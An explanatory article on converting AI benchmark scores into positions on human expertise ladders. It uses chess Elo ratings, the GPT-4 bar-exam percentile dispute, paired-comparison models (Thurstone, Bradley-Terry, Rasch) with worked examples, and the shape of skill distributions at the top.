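# Placing AI benchmark scores on human expertise ladders with paired-comparison models

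## Human skill ladders and what it means to place a machine on one

An expertise ladder is an ordered set of human skill levels in one activity, from beginner to the best in the world. Chess has a finely graded ladder, with a published rating for every regular tournament player. Law and medicine have coarser ones made of exams, licences and job titles. A human tier is a group of people treated as a single level on a ladder, such as average adults, practising specialists or the few people at the very top.

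Companies and journalists often describe AI systems by their place on these ladders, saying that a program is "at expert level" or would finish "in the top 1%". The wording doesn't show whether the claim rests on careful measurement or on almost nothing. To judge it, a reader needs to know which test the program took, which people also took it, and how the distance between the program and those people was measured. Most readers will think to ask about the test and the people, but the measure of distance causes at least as much trouble. Chess is the easiest example of why.

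### Four ways to state a chess player's level

The simplest measure is a raw score, the points won out of the points available. A chess game gives one point for a win and half a point for a draw, so five wins, two draws and three losses make 6 out of 10. That score means little unless we know how strong the opponents were. For a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), 6 out of 10 is a poor result against schoolchildren but a good one against other grandmasters.

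A percentile is the percentage of a group that a person outperforms, and a rank is the person's position in the group, counting from the top.

A rating is a number that represents a player's strength. A statistical model estimates ratings from results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will do against each other. The usual unit is the Elo point, named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised the system for chess. The model predicts an expected score, which is the average result with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, or an expected score of about 0.91 per game. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) adopted Elo's system in 1970 and now publishes a new rating list every month.

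Three players from FIDE's 2026 lists show how these measures behave. In April, an International Master (the title one step below grandmaster) was rated 2177 and ranked 9,556th among active players. In May, another International Master was rated 2400 and ranked 1,696th. Magnus Carlsen of Norway leads the December list with 2804. Converting ranks to percentiles also requires the size of the list. Friedel (2025), in *Chess Statistics Today*, counted 502,209 players on the list for slow games, about a year before the ranks used here. The percentiles in the table are based on that total and each player's rank among all listed players, active or not.

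| Measure | Player at 2177 | Player at 2400 | Carlsen, at 2804 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected raw score, 100 games against opponents at 1500 | 98.0 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| Expected raw score, 100 games against opponents at 2600 | 8 | 24 | 76 |
| Percentile among listed players | 95.2 | 99.4 | above 99.99 |
| Rank among active players | 9,556 | 1,696 | 1 |
| Rating | 2177 | 2400 | 2804 |

The step from 2177 to 2400 is much longer than the step from 2400 to Carlsen when measured by percentile (4.2 percentage points against 0.6) or by rank (7,860 places against 1,695). But measured by rating, the step from 2400 to Carlsen is nearly twice as long, at 404 points against 223.

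Raw scores can support either view. Against opponents at 1500, who are ordinary club players, Carlsen gains half a point in a hundred games over the player at 2400, and nobody could detect that difference in practice. This is a ceiling effect: the test is too easy to separate the strongest people who take it. Against opponents at 2600 the same two players are 52 points apart. (The raw scores in the table come from the rating formula, which is less trustworthy across gaps as wide as 900 points, where weaker players do better than the formula predicts.)

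All of these numbers are correct, but they are useful for different questions. A team captain who wants to know how many people could replace the player at 2400 should look at the rank. If the player wants to know how he would do in a long match with Carlsen, he should look at the rating, which implies about 9 points in 100 games. He can learn from the percentile that he is rare among tournament players, but almost nothing about how badly the match would go.

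Online discussions of AI progress sometimes use chess to make this point, with round figures of 2400 for the 10,000th best player and 2850 for the best. Both figures are too high for the current lists. In May 2026, FIDE had a player rated 2150 in 11,307th place among active players, so the 10,000th active player must be close to 2170. With inactive players included, a player rated 2285 was in 9,790th place. The 2400 figure was already too high in July 2015, when only about 2,200 active players were rated at or above it. The 2850 figure was about right then, when Carlsen was rated 2853. According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), he has since lost almost 20 points at one event in Budapest, and his 2804 is his lowest rating since November 2010. The corrected figures strengthen the argument, because the best player leads the 10,000th by roughly 630 points among active players, or 520 if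 inactive players count, rather than 450.

Equal steps in rank can reflect very different gaps in strength. In December 2026, Carlsen led the two players behind him by 12 rating points, which gives an expected score of about 52 out of 100 games, while the gap between fourth and fifth place was 24. A rank also depends on which players are counted. A player rated 2271 who has stopped competing is 11,116th overall on FIDE's site but has no active rank.

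Ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them. In April 2018 the American player Tatev Abrahamyan was rated 2366 on the international list and 2473 on the United States list. The same caution applies to ratings from different years. Friedel shows that Garry Kasparov led the world in 1993 with 2805, one point more than Carlsen has now. These ratings measure how far each man stood above his contemporaries, so they don't show who would have won if the two had played.

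### Benchmarks, human baselines and the choice of group

A chess program can get a rating by playing opponents who already have one. For most of what AI systems do, there are no rated opponents, so researchers use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, such as a few hundred exam questions, a set of programming problems or a collection of images with questions about them. Anyone can run the same benchmark on different systems and compare the results. Each system gets a raw score, such as 75 percent correct. Placing that score on a human skill ladder requires a human baseline, which is a measurement of how people do on the same test.

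The baseline may be one number, such as the average of a dozen specialists, or a whole distribution of scores, which gives a percentile. Either way, the result depends on who took the test. Friedel counts about 658 active rated chess players in China and some 26,500 rated players in Germany. China has fewer because most Chinese who like board games play xiangqi, a different form of chess. Ten players are therefore the top 1.5 percent of the Chinese group but the top 0.04 percent of the German one. China's ten best have the higher average rating, so ranking each country's top ten by national percentile would wrongly put Germany ahead.

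A percentile is also uninformative if the comparison group is too wide. Hundreds of millions of people have played chess at some time, and among all of them, the player rated 2177 is in roughly the top 0.01 percent rather than the top 5 percent. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so a program that reads chest X-rays about as well as a weak radiologist does it better than 99 percent of people. That percentile doesn't help a hospital decide whether to use the program.

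### The bar exam percentile

The choice of comparison group was central to a dispute about GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI reported that the model had placed "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, the test that American law graduates must pass to practise. According to Tech Brew (2024), a separate paper released before OpenAI's report had found that the model scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. The 90th-percentile result soon became one of the most widely repeated claims about the model.

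Illinois Tech, the university of one of that paper's co-authors, reports in *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* that GPT-4 scored 75 percent against a human average of 68, which it equated with the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 had scored 50 percent, which put it at the 10th percentile. A gain of 25 points in raw score therefore became a gain of 80 points in percentile. Human scores cluster in the middle of the range, so a machine whose score rises steadily through it will seem to overtake many of them suddenly.

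Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the 90th-percentile figure to approximate score conversions from the February sitting of the exam in Illinois. Most law graduates take the exam in July. February candidates, many of whom failed in July, score well below candidates in general. Compared with a recent July sitting, GPT-4 scored just under the 69th percentile overall and at about the 48th on essays. Among first-time candidates, Martínez estimated that it was at the 62nd percentile overall and the 42nd on essays. Among those who passed, who are licensed or about to be, it was at about the 48th overall and the 15th on essays.

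One exam result thus moved from the top tenth to slightly below the middle as the comparison group changed from February candidates to new lawyers. Martínez had a view about which group was right. In remarks to a New York State Bar Association course, which appear in Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, he favoured first-time candidates, or, for anyone who wants to compare the model with an actual lawyer, those who pass. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

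Martínez can be right even if the first figure is true, and GPT-4 may well have outscored nine in ten of the people who sat the exam that February. But readers will take "test-takers" to mean an ordinary group of law graduates, and the claim was usually repeated as evidence that the model was as good as a strong lawyer. The last comparison is the relevant one for judging that, and in it the model was middling overall and poor at the written part. Even that comparison covers only exam performance, which is one part of a lawyer's work.

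### Reporting since the dispute

Newer models have replaced GPT-4, so its exact percentile now matters mainly as a lesson in method. Some reporting rules reflect part of that lesson. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of AI systems in chemistry and biology. Developers who follow it report how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited, what conditions they worked under, and any important difference between their test and the AI's. Developers with no human baseline have to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference. If the bar exam claim had included this information, readers could have seen that it compared GPT-4 with February candidates.

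Benchmark reports often lack a human baseline or details of how it was measured. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that answer questions about images. A language model found the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry against the source. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and 47 of those gave it as a number. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people who took the test, and only one gave the screen resolution. The audit covers a single kind of benchmark, so the shares may differ for other kinds.

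The missing time limits matter because people do much worse when they have to hurry. The international chess federation, FIDE, keeps separate rating lists for slow games, faster games known as rapid, and blitz, which is faster still. The International Master rated 2400 in slow games is rated 2206 in rapid and 2147 in blitz. The three player pools differ, so the ratings do not convert exactly, but chess players would not cite a blitz result as proof of strength in slow games without mentioning the time limit. When a human baseline is reported without a time limit, readers cannot tell whether the AI beat people who had time to think or people who were rushing.

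### Two questions about machines on the ladder

Placing an AI on a human skill ladder means converting its raw benchmark score into a position among human tiers, which requires choosing a test, a group of people and a scale. This is difficult because the best people in the field mostly have not taken the benchmark. Rating models offer one way to do it. They can treat each exam question as a kind of opponent, which puts the machine, the questions and the people on one scale. Evidence is needed to determine whether the resulting ratings deserve as much trust as chess ratings.

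The last steps to the top are hard to forecast partly because the remaining distance depends on the scale. Suppose a machine has reached the level of the chess player rated 2400, and a forecaster has to estimate how much longer it will need to match the best human. It is nearly there by percentile, with 0.6 of a point left to gain, but it still has 404 rating points to go, about as many as separate it from a strong amateur at about 2000. The forecaster also has to guess which scale governs the machine's progress and how fast it will move along that scale. Forecasters have sometimes expected machines to beat the best humans earlier than they did, and sometimes later.

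## How paired comparisons become ratings

The method behind chess ratings comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical scale, such as the excellence of handwriting or opinions on disputed public issues.

Thurstone started from the fact that people's judgments are inconsistent. An observer who looks at the same handwriting sample several times gets a slightly better or worse impression each time, scattered around a typical value. Shown two samples, the observer prefers whichever makes the better impression at that moment. If the typical values are far apart, the better sample wins nearly every time, and if they are close, each wins about half the time. The share of wins therefore measures the distance between the typical values.

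In the simplest version, which Thurstone labelled Case V, impressions of every sample follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. The distance between two samples, measured in standard deviations of those impressions, is 1.414 times *x*, where *x* is the point on the standard normal curve with the winning share below it. A sample that wins 76 percent of its comparisons with a rival has an *x* of about 0.71, so it stands about one standard deviation above that rival. Elo's chess system sets this standard deviation at 200 points. Thurstone admitted that he had chosen the bell shape partly by definition, and he called the resulting scale "at best an artificial construct".

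Two years later the mathematician Ernst Zermelo took up chess tournaments. His paper, translated as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001), opens with the usual arrangement, in which everyone meets everyone else equally often and the number of wins decides the ranking. As Glickman (2013) explains in *Introductory note to 1928 (= 1929)*, Zermelo mostly wanted to handle tournaments without that balance, where a simple count of wins is unfair. He gave each player a positive strength *u*, and Vega Chess' *The Zermelo Model, Tournament Graphs, Laplacians* writes out his rule for the chance that player *i* beats player *j*:

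P = u_i / (u_i + u_j)

In Zermelo's model, a player of strength 3 has a 75% chance of beating a player of strength 1. Zermelo looked for the strengths that make the actual results most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same rule in 1952, and it is now usually named after them. They were interested in taste tests, where people find it hard to score ten samples of a food but can say which of two they prefer. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, credits Zermelo with what seems to be the first version and notes that Ford found it again in 1957.

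Elo points are the logarithms of these strengths, multiplied by 400. If player *i* leads player *j* by *D* points, the ratio of their strengths is 10^(D/400), and the Bradley-Terry rule becomes the logistic formula:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64 percent, 200 points gives 76 percent and 400 points gives 91 percent. The scale is logarithmic, so rating leads add when strength ratios multiply. If A is three times as strong as B, and B three times as strong as C, then A is nine times as strong as C, and the two leads of 191 points add up to 382.

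### Fitting three players by hand

Bradley's review includes an example small enough to work through with a pocket calculator. Judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets, two samples at a time. One judge compared each pair of diets five times, so each diet appeared in ten comparisons. If each comparison is treated as a game, diets A, B and C won 7, 5 and 3 of their ten games.

The best-fitting strengths are those for which every player's predicted number of wins equals the actual number. For A, this means

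7 = 5 × a/(a + b) + 5 × a/(a + c)

and B and C have equations of the same kind. The usual way to solve them is to guess and improve. For each opponent, divide the number of games by the sum of the two players' strengths, and add up the results. A player's new strength is the number of wins divided by that total. Starting from one third each, A's total is 5/(2/3) + 5/(2/3) = 15, so A's new strength is 7/15, or 0.467. After each round, rescale the three strengths so that they add up to 1.

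| Round | A | B | C | A's lead over B (Elo points) | B's lead over C (Elo points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 58 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.318 | 0.177 | 81 | 102 |
| 3 | 0.521 | 0.308 | 0.171 | 91 | 102 |
| Final | 0.532 | 0.299 | 0.168 | 100 | 100 |

According to Bradley, about ten rounds usually give four correct decimals. Here, the ratings put A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. At those ratings, A should score 64 percent against B and 76 percent against C, for a total of 5 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.76 = 7, which matches its actual total.

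The ratings depend only on the totals, so they would be the same whether A won 3–2 against B and 4–1 against C, or 5–0 against B and 2–3 against C. In the second case, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of ratings can describe. The fit therefore needs a check against the individual pairings. Bradley describes one that compares the model's predictions with the observed share of wins in each pair. He applied it to 372 judgments of four versions of a food product and found no reason to doubt the model.

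Nobody in that experiment compared the third version directly with the fourth. The fitted strengths still predict that the third would win about 62 percent of the time, because both were compared with the first two. In the same way, ratings can place an AI beside people it has never faced, using the opponents they have in common. The prediction depends on the assumption that one number per player is enough, and the data couldn't test that assumption for the pair that was never compared.

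The pork example also had a second judge, who preferred diet A in one of its ten tastings and each of the other two diets in seven of ten. For this judge, A is 382 points below both rivals. Pooling the two judges' results puts A last, 94 points behind B, which describes neither judge well. A rating always depends on the conditions that produced it, including who did the judging.

### Elo's running update

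The fit above uses all the results at once, and one new game means solving everything again. Elo's system, which chess adopted before cheap computing, adjusts the old rating after new results:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K determines how fast ratings move. FIDE's current regulations (2023) set K at 40 for newcomers and most juniors, 20 for other players below 2400, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400.

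Suppose A, B and C are chess players who all start at 1500 with K at 20, and they play the same fifteen games within one monthly rating period. A was expected to score 5 points and scored 7, so A gains 40 rating points. C loses 40 and B stays at 1500. The gaps from A to B and from B to C are now 40 points each, although the full fit gives 100. If the players repeat the same scores in the next two months, the gaps grow to about 63 and then 77, approaching 100.

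The slowness is partly deliberate. People improve and decline, so a chess federation wants old results to fade. *Some comments on the Rating system*, an older FIDE handbook page, describes K as a stabilising influence and estimates that with K at 10 a rating "turns over" in roughly 75 games. But a running update depends on the order of results. If ratings change after every game, a player who beats an equal and then loses to the same opponent ends at 1499.4, while a player who loses first and then wins ends at 1500.6. A full fit gives both records the same rating.

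The case for a running update is weaker for AI systems, because a released model with fixed weights doesn't get better between games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason for refitting all the results together. The paper describes Game Arena, a platform from Google DeepMind and Kaggle where language models play one another at ten games, including chess, poker and checkers. It also shows that a rating needs more than game results.

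### The missing zero

If every player's rating rises by 500 points, no prediction changes, because the formula uses only the differences between ratings. Results therefore cannot determine where the scale begins. Thurstone chose one specimen as his origin, Bradley makes all the strengths add up to 1, and FIDE calls its scale arbitrary. To give the numbers a fixed meaning, somebody has to choose an anchor, a player or group whose rating serves as the reference point for the others.

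Plomecka and colleagues fitted ratings to 8,838 chess games among 39 language models, setting the weakest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0. The strongest, Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated 1647.7. That means only that Carbon is about 1648 points above Sonnet, so its rating can't be compared directly with a FIDE rating of 1648, which is that of a decent club player. If Sonnet played like a person rated 300, Carbon would be at 1948 on the human scale, and if Sonnet played like a person rated 800, Carbon would be at 2448. Both possibilities fit the games equally well, and no number of additional games among the same models would show which is right.

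The ratings support comparisons within the pool. Carbon is rated 188 points above the second-ranked model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Carbon should score about 75 out of 100 against it.

The zero point can also move when nothing about the players has changed. The second-weakest chess model, Claude Opus 4.6, has a rating of 50. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 left the list and the same rule applied, Carbon would drop to about 1597. For their combined ranking over all ten games, Plomecka and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the average of 15 unchanged models at its original value of 165.49. Carbon's rating on that scale is 424.

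In *ArtifactArena* (2026), Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues had language models design robots that try to push each other off a platform in a simulation, then fitted Bradley-Terry ratings to the matches. GPT-6 Astra came first with a rating of 1539. In Game Arena, the same model is rated 1437 in chess and 313 in the combined ranking. These figures don't show that it is better at designing robots than at chess, because the ratings come from different pools.

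Linking Game Arena's chess scale to FIDE's would take games against opponents who already have human ratings. One such opponent is enough in principle, since only a single constant is unknown, but relying on one is risky because any quirk in how the models play that opponent shifts every model's rating. Bradley calls a set of comparisons connected if the players cannot be split into two groups that never play each other. If a pool of people and a pool of machines have no games or opponents in common, the rating gap between them is undefined, however many games each pool plays internally.

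### How uncertain a rating is

More games reduce the random error in a rating. Suppose a player meets an opponent of known strength *n* times, and the player's true expected score is *p*. If every game is a win or a loss, the observed score will typically miss *p* by √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error of a proportion.

To turn that error into rating points, divide it by the slope of the logistic curve, which is how much the expected score rises for each extra point of rating. The slope is p(1 − p)/173.7, where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. The division leaves

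standard error = 173.7 / √(n p (1 − p)) Elo points

For 100 games between equally strong players, *p* is 0.5 and the standard error is 173.7/√25, or 35 points. A 95 percent interval extends about 70 points in each direction, so 100 games are barely enough to distinguish two players 70 points apart.

If the player instead scores 95 percent, the standard error of the observed score falls from 5 percentage points to 2.2. But the curve is nearly flat there, so each percentage point corresponds to about 37 rating points, compared with 7 at 50 percent. The standard error of the rating is therefore 173.7/√4.75, or 80 points. It would take about 526 such games to estimate the rating as precisely as 100 even games would. At 99 percent, the standard error of the rating from 100 games is 175 points.

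Thurstone likewise warned in 1927 that a proportion of 0.99 is less reliable than one of 0.55, and he proposed weights to correct for this. Plomecka and colleagues apply the idea in a scheduler that gives a pair of models fewer matches once their order is clear. Pairs within 40 points of each other received 96 percent of the matches allowed, and pairs at least 500 points apart received 16 percent. Across the ten games, the method saved about 62 percent of matches.

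Game Arena's published intervals come from a bootstrap, in which the researchers resampled the recorded games 500 times and refitted the ratings each time to see how much they varied. Models in the chess pool played about 450 games each on average. For that many games between evenly matched players, the formula predicts an interval of about ±32 points. Carbon's interval runs from 1608 to 1687, or about ±39. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which loses most of its games, has an interval from −111 to 78, even though its rating is 0 by definition.

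These intervals account for chance variation in the sampled games, but not for the missing link to human ratings or the possibility that a single rating describes a model poorly.

### Players who never lose

The formula divides by zero at a score of 100 percent, which reflects a real gap in the evidence, since a perfect record sets no upper limit on the lead. If a player's true lead is 400 points, the probability of winning ten games out of ten is 39 percent. It is 91 percent for a lead of 800 points and 99 percent for 1200. The probability keeps rising as the lead grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

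The same problem can arise with groups. Bradley considers a case in which two products always beat two others. The results still show how the products within each group compare, but the distance between the groups has no finite estimate. According to Glickman, the first half of Zermelo's paper is about dividing tournaments into such groups so that the calculation has a solution.

The standard remedy is a prior, a statement of which ratings are plausible before any games take place. Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, worked this out for the Bradley-Terry model. FIDE does something similar in a form that any club player can follow. When it calculates a newcomer's first rating, it adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. Someone who wins all five of their first games, against opponents averaging 1800, counts as having scored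 6 out of 7, and FIDE's table turns this into a rating of 2109. With only the real games the score would be 100 percent. The regulations call the rating difference for that score "necessarily indeterminate" and show it as 800, which would make the newcomer a 2600 player, on a par with strong grandmasters. (FIDE also caps first ratings at 2200.)

Game Arena's scheduler fits ratings with a penalty, or prior, that pulls every model towards the middle of the pool. The leaderboard uses a separate fit without it. At the scheduler's default setting, a model that beats a mid-pool opponent 10–0 is rated 284 points above that opponent, and one that wins 100–0 is rated 583 points above. If the prior were twice as wide, the 10–0 result would give a lead of about 460 points. So when an AI has won every game against the best available humans, the size of its estimated lead depends largely on the prior,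 and only games against stronger opponents can show how large the lead really is.

### The far ends of the curve

Thurstone's bell curve and the Bradley-Terry logistic curve are nearly the same in the middle. Bradley cites an experiment comparing typists' carbon papers in which the two models gave very similar results. FIDE's official table still follows a bell curve. A standard deviation of about 286 points reproduces most of it, close to the 283 that Thurstone's Case V would give with a unit of 200. FIDE's older handbook page describes the logistic formula as a close approximation to the table, and it is for most games between people.

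| Rating lead | Expected score, bell curve | Expected score, logistic | Points dropped in 1,000 games, bell curve | Points dropped in 1,000 games, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.7% | 64.0% | 363 | 360 |
| 200 | 75.8% | 76.0% | 242 | 240 |
| 400 | 91.9% | 90.9% | 81 | 91 |
| 600 | 98.2% | 96.9% | 18 | 31 |
| 800 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 3 | 10 |
| 1000 | 99.98% | 99.7% | 0.2 | 3 |

The normal and logistic curves give nearly the same expected scores for rating gaps up to 400 points, but at a gap of 1000 the stronger player is expected to lose about 14 times as many game points under the logistic curve. Converting scores into rating gaps also gives different results. A score of 99 percent corresponds to a gap of 677 points in FIDE's table and 798 in the logistic formula. FIDE's table is also coarse in this range, since it assigns 99 percent to every gap from 620 to 735 points and 100 percent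 to any wider gap.

Very strong machines get their ratings from very lopsided matches. In the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, one player calculates that a chess program that beat Carlsen (then rated 2839) by 99 to 1 would reach 3516, and that an improved program that beat the first by 99 to 1 would reach 4193. The logistic formula gives 3637 and 4435 for the same results. Another player objects that a program that always beats a seven-year-old could claim any rating at all. Both have a point. The arithmetic is correct, but each match adds the uncertainty of a very lopsided result, and after two matches the choice of curve alone changes the rating by more than 240 points.

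Game results could show which curve is better at a given rating gap, but it would take many lopsided games. At a gap of 800 points, the two predicted scores differ by about seven points in a thousand games, and few organisers would schedule a thousand games between a grandmaster and an ordinary club player. Long ladders are safer when they consist of many moderate steps. Game Arena's 1648-point chess scale is built this way, with 39 models spread along it and most games played between near neighbours. The logistic formula predicts an upset between the top and bottom models in about one in 13,000 games, so games between those two give very little information about the distance between them.

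### Questions as opponents

A benchmark question can take the place of an opponent, with a correct answer counted as a win for the person and a wrong answer as a loss. Each question then has a difficulty on the same scale as people's abilities, and the chance of a correct answer follows the same logistic curve, applied to ability minus difficulty.

This is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It is the simplest of the item response models that testing organisations use. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* (2000), a short article in a measurement newsletter, compares the two formulas, which have the same form except that Zermelo's has two players where Rasch's has a person and a test item. The Rasch model works when people have answered only some of the questions, for the same reason that Zermelo's works when some games are unplayed.

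Suppose an AI correctly answers 75 of 100 questions, each with a difficulty of 1500. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to 191 points, so the AI's rating is 1691, with a standard error of 40 points. If the questions differ in difficulty, the AI's rating is the value at which the predicted number of correct answers equals the actual number, as in the pork example.

Ratings can reverse the order of raw scores. Someone who gets 75 percent on a test whose questions are all at 1200 is rated 1391, while someone who gets 40 percent on a test at 1700 is rated 1630. The second person did better, provided that both difficulties are on the same scale, which requires some people to have attempted questions from both tests. An AI can also be rated this way on programming contests, by counting each solved problem as a win.

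The limits of paired comparisons also apply here. The difficulties need an anchor, which human test-takers with known ratings can provide. Because of the ceiling effect, a test that the AI answers perfectly gives no upper limit on its ability, and one that it answers almost perfectly gives a very wide interval, since p(1 − p) is small.

Using questions as opponents also creates problems that human opponents don't. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing still gets about 25 percent, and the Rasch model will put that person only 191 points below the average question. The model also assumes that all questions separate strong from weak test-takers equally sharply, though broader item response models relax this. Plomecka and colleagues, who argue for using games instead, point out that a fixed set of questions can leak into an AI's training data. A question that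 is hard for people may then be easy for the AI, so its difficulty for people would no longer be a fair measure of how strong an opponent the AI has beaten.

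## How human skill is spread at the top

A rating gap predicts how two players will do against each other, but not how many people have ratings in between. Converting "top 1 percent" to a rating, or a rating to "one in a million", also requires knowing how skill is distributed. For strong AI systems, the part of the distribution that matters is the upper tail, where the few best people are.

### From rarity to rating

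If ratings in some activity follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 300 points, the edge of the top 10 percent is 1.28 standard deviations, or 384.5 points, above average. The edge of the top 1 percent is at 2.33 standard deviations, or 697.9 points, which is 313 points higher. The edge of the top 0.1 percent is only 229 points above that.

The steps keep shrinking because a bell curve thins out faster the further it gets from the average. In this example, each tenfold cut in the share of people above a rating takes a rise of roughly 690 points divided by the number of standard deviations already climbed from the average. This overestimates the rise, but by less and less towards the top.

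In an exponential tail, by contrast, the share of people above a level falls by the same factor with every equal increase in level, so each tenfold cut in that share takes the same increase. In a power-law tail, the share above a level *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), so each tenfold cut multiplies *x* by 10^(1/α) and takes a larger increase than the one before. In the table, the first tenfold cut takes the same increase in level on all three curves.

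| Step in rarity | Bell curve | Exponential tail | Power-law tail (α = 3.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 1% | 313 | 313 | 313 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 229 | 313 | 569 |
| 0.1% to 0.01% | 189 | 313 | 1,033 |
| 0.01% to 0.001% | 164 | 313 | 1,875 |
| 0.001% to 0.0001% | 147 | 313 | 3,403 |
| Whole climb | 1,042 | 1,567 | 7,193 |

One-in-a-million skill can be about 1,000 points above the top tenth or several times that, depending on the tail of the skill distribution. Data on ordinary people hardly help to choose between the possible curves, since the curves can agree closely up to the top 1 percent and then diverge.

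The shape of the skill distribution also depends on the scale used to measure it. Elo ratings measure Bradley-Terry strength on a logarithmic scale, so if ratings follow a bell curve, strengths follow a lognormal curve, which has a long right tail. If ratings have an exponential tail, strengths have a power-law tail. Two researchers could therefore study the same players and disagree about how exceptional the best are, only because one used ratings and the other used strengths.

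### The best of a large group

The best person in a group of *N* is typically a little above the level that one person in *N* reaches. With the same bell curve, the best of 100 people is typically about 740 points above average, the best of 10,000 about 1,140 and the best of a million about 1,450. Going from 100 people to a million therefore raises the best member's level by about 710 points, although the average stays the same. With an exponential tail, each tenfold increase in the group would add 313 points, or about 1,250 over the same range.

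An activity that a million people practise seriously has a stronger top performer than one that a few hundred practise, even if the typical practitioners are equally good. Beating "the best human" is therefore a different achievement for a machine in each activity.

The argument only works for groups that are otherwise alike. If Germany's 26,500 rated chess players and China's 658 all came from the bell curve above, the best German would typically be rated about 290 points above the best Chinese player. But China's top ten are stronger than Germany's, so the two groups can't be random draws from one curve. Perhaps a country where chess is a minority game has few casual players on the rating list and a larger share of dedicated ones.

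### The top of the chess list

The chess list gives a rough picture of how quickly the number of players falls at the top of a real skill distribution. The International Masters rated 2177 and 2400 are in the top 4.8 percent and the top 0.6 percent, so in that range the share of players at or above a given rating falls tenfold about every 250 points. Between 2400 and Carlsen's 2804, the number of players falls from about 3,000 to one, or tenfold roughly every 116 points.

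The steps in chess rating therefore shrink towards the top, and more sharply than on a bell curve. A bell curve drawn through the ratings of the two International Masters has a standard deviation of about 260 points and predicts that the best of half a million players would typically be rated near 2970. Carlsen's rating of 2804 and his record of 2882 are both well below that.

Two players are weak evidence for the shape of a curve. The list also mixes children, club players and professionals, whose ratings may not follow a single normal distribution. Draws and the limits of perfect play may compress ratings at the top. But these figures show no sign of a heavy tail in chess ratings, and an exponential tail would need steps near the top as large as those lower down.

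### How ratings grow with practice

The crowding may be partly because practice adds less and less. Psychologists have measured learning in many skills, from rolling cigars to surgery, and usually find fast early gains followed by a long flattening. In *The Learning Curve for Chess Skill*, Howard (2018) looked for the same pattern in FIDE's records, counting rated games instead of years because a player may compete often one year and hardly at all the next.

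His earlier study followed 387 players, most of them grandmasters, who had joined the list by age 14 and played at least 750 rated games. On average they came close to their peak after about 750 games. Some barely improved after joining, possibly because they had already spent years in national tournaments. To get nearer the start of the curve, Howard then took the 23 players who had joined by age nine, had played at least 1,000 games and had gained at least 300 points. Their average rating fits a simple formula:

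rating = 1580 × games^0.069

The formula gives a rating of about 2070 after 50 games, 2170 after 100, 2430 after 500 and 2545 after 1,000. A player gains about two points per game between the 50th and 100th games, and about a quarter of a point per game between the 500th and 1,000th. When Howard fitted the formula to the first 199 games alone, it predicted an average rating of 2536 at 1,049 games. The actual average was 2549.

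In the formula, each doubling of games adds 100 points or more for as long as the player continues, although Howard describes the real curve as nearly flat after about 1,000 games. The exponent also depends on the arbitrary zero of the rating scale, so the formula is best read as a convenient summary of 23 careers.

The formula failed for the strongest player, Carlsen. From his first 199 games, it predicted a rating of 3023 at 749 games and 3174 at 1,049, but his actual ratings were 2826 and 2853. His early climb was steep but slowed much sooner than the formula implied.

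The 23 players are also a selected group. A child who joined the list at eight and gave up after 200 games, or who gained only 100 points in a thousand games, isn't among them. Their curve describes how successful players improve, so it can't be used to predict how much an ordinary player would gain over a thousand games.

### Output in the professions

Few professions have anything like a rating list, so researchers who study them count what people produce instead. They have been arguing since 2012 about what the counts imply.

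*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) challenged the assumption that performance at work follows a bell curve. It fitted both a bell curve and a Pareto curve (a power law) to each of 198 samples, covering 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Its largest study counted the articles that 490,185 authors published in the five leading journals of their fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The Pareto curve fitted better in all 54 fields. In agriculture, for example, a bell curve predicts that about 35 of 25,006 authors would have ten or more articles, but 460 did. Among 3,313 people with Grammy nominations, a bell curve predicts that 5 would have more than ten, but 64 did.

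A bell curve was bound to fit these publication counts poorly. Authors entered the sample by publishing at least one article, so the counts start at one and pile up there. In agriculture, where the mean is 1.91 articles and the standard deviation is 2.54, a bell curve gives about 23 percent of authors fewer than zero articles. O'Boyle and Aguinis showed that the bell curve is wrong for these counts, but not which of the many curves with a long right tail is right.

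In their data on politicians, the fit depended on how service was counted. The Pareto curve fitted better than the bell curve in 31 of 42 samples. All eleven exceptions were snapshots of one sitting legislature, which counted only each member's service so far. Every sample that covered a legislature's whole history favoured the Pareto curve. In the US House sample, for example, 173 of 8,976 members had served more than 13 terms, while a bell curve predicts 13.

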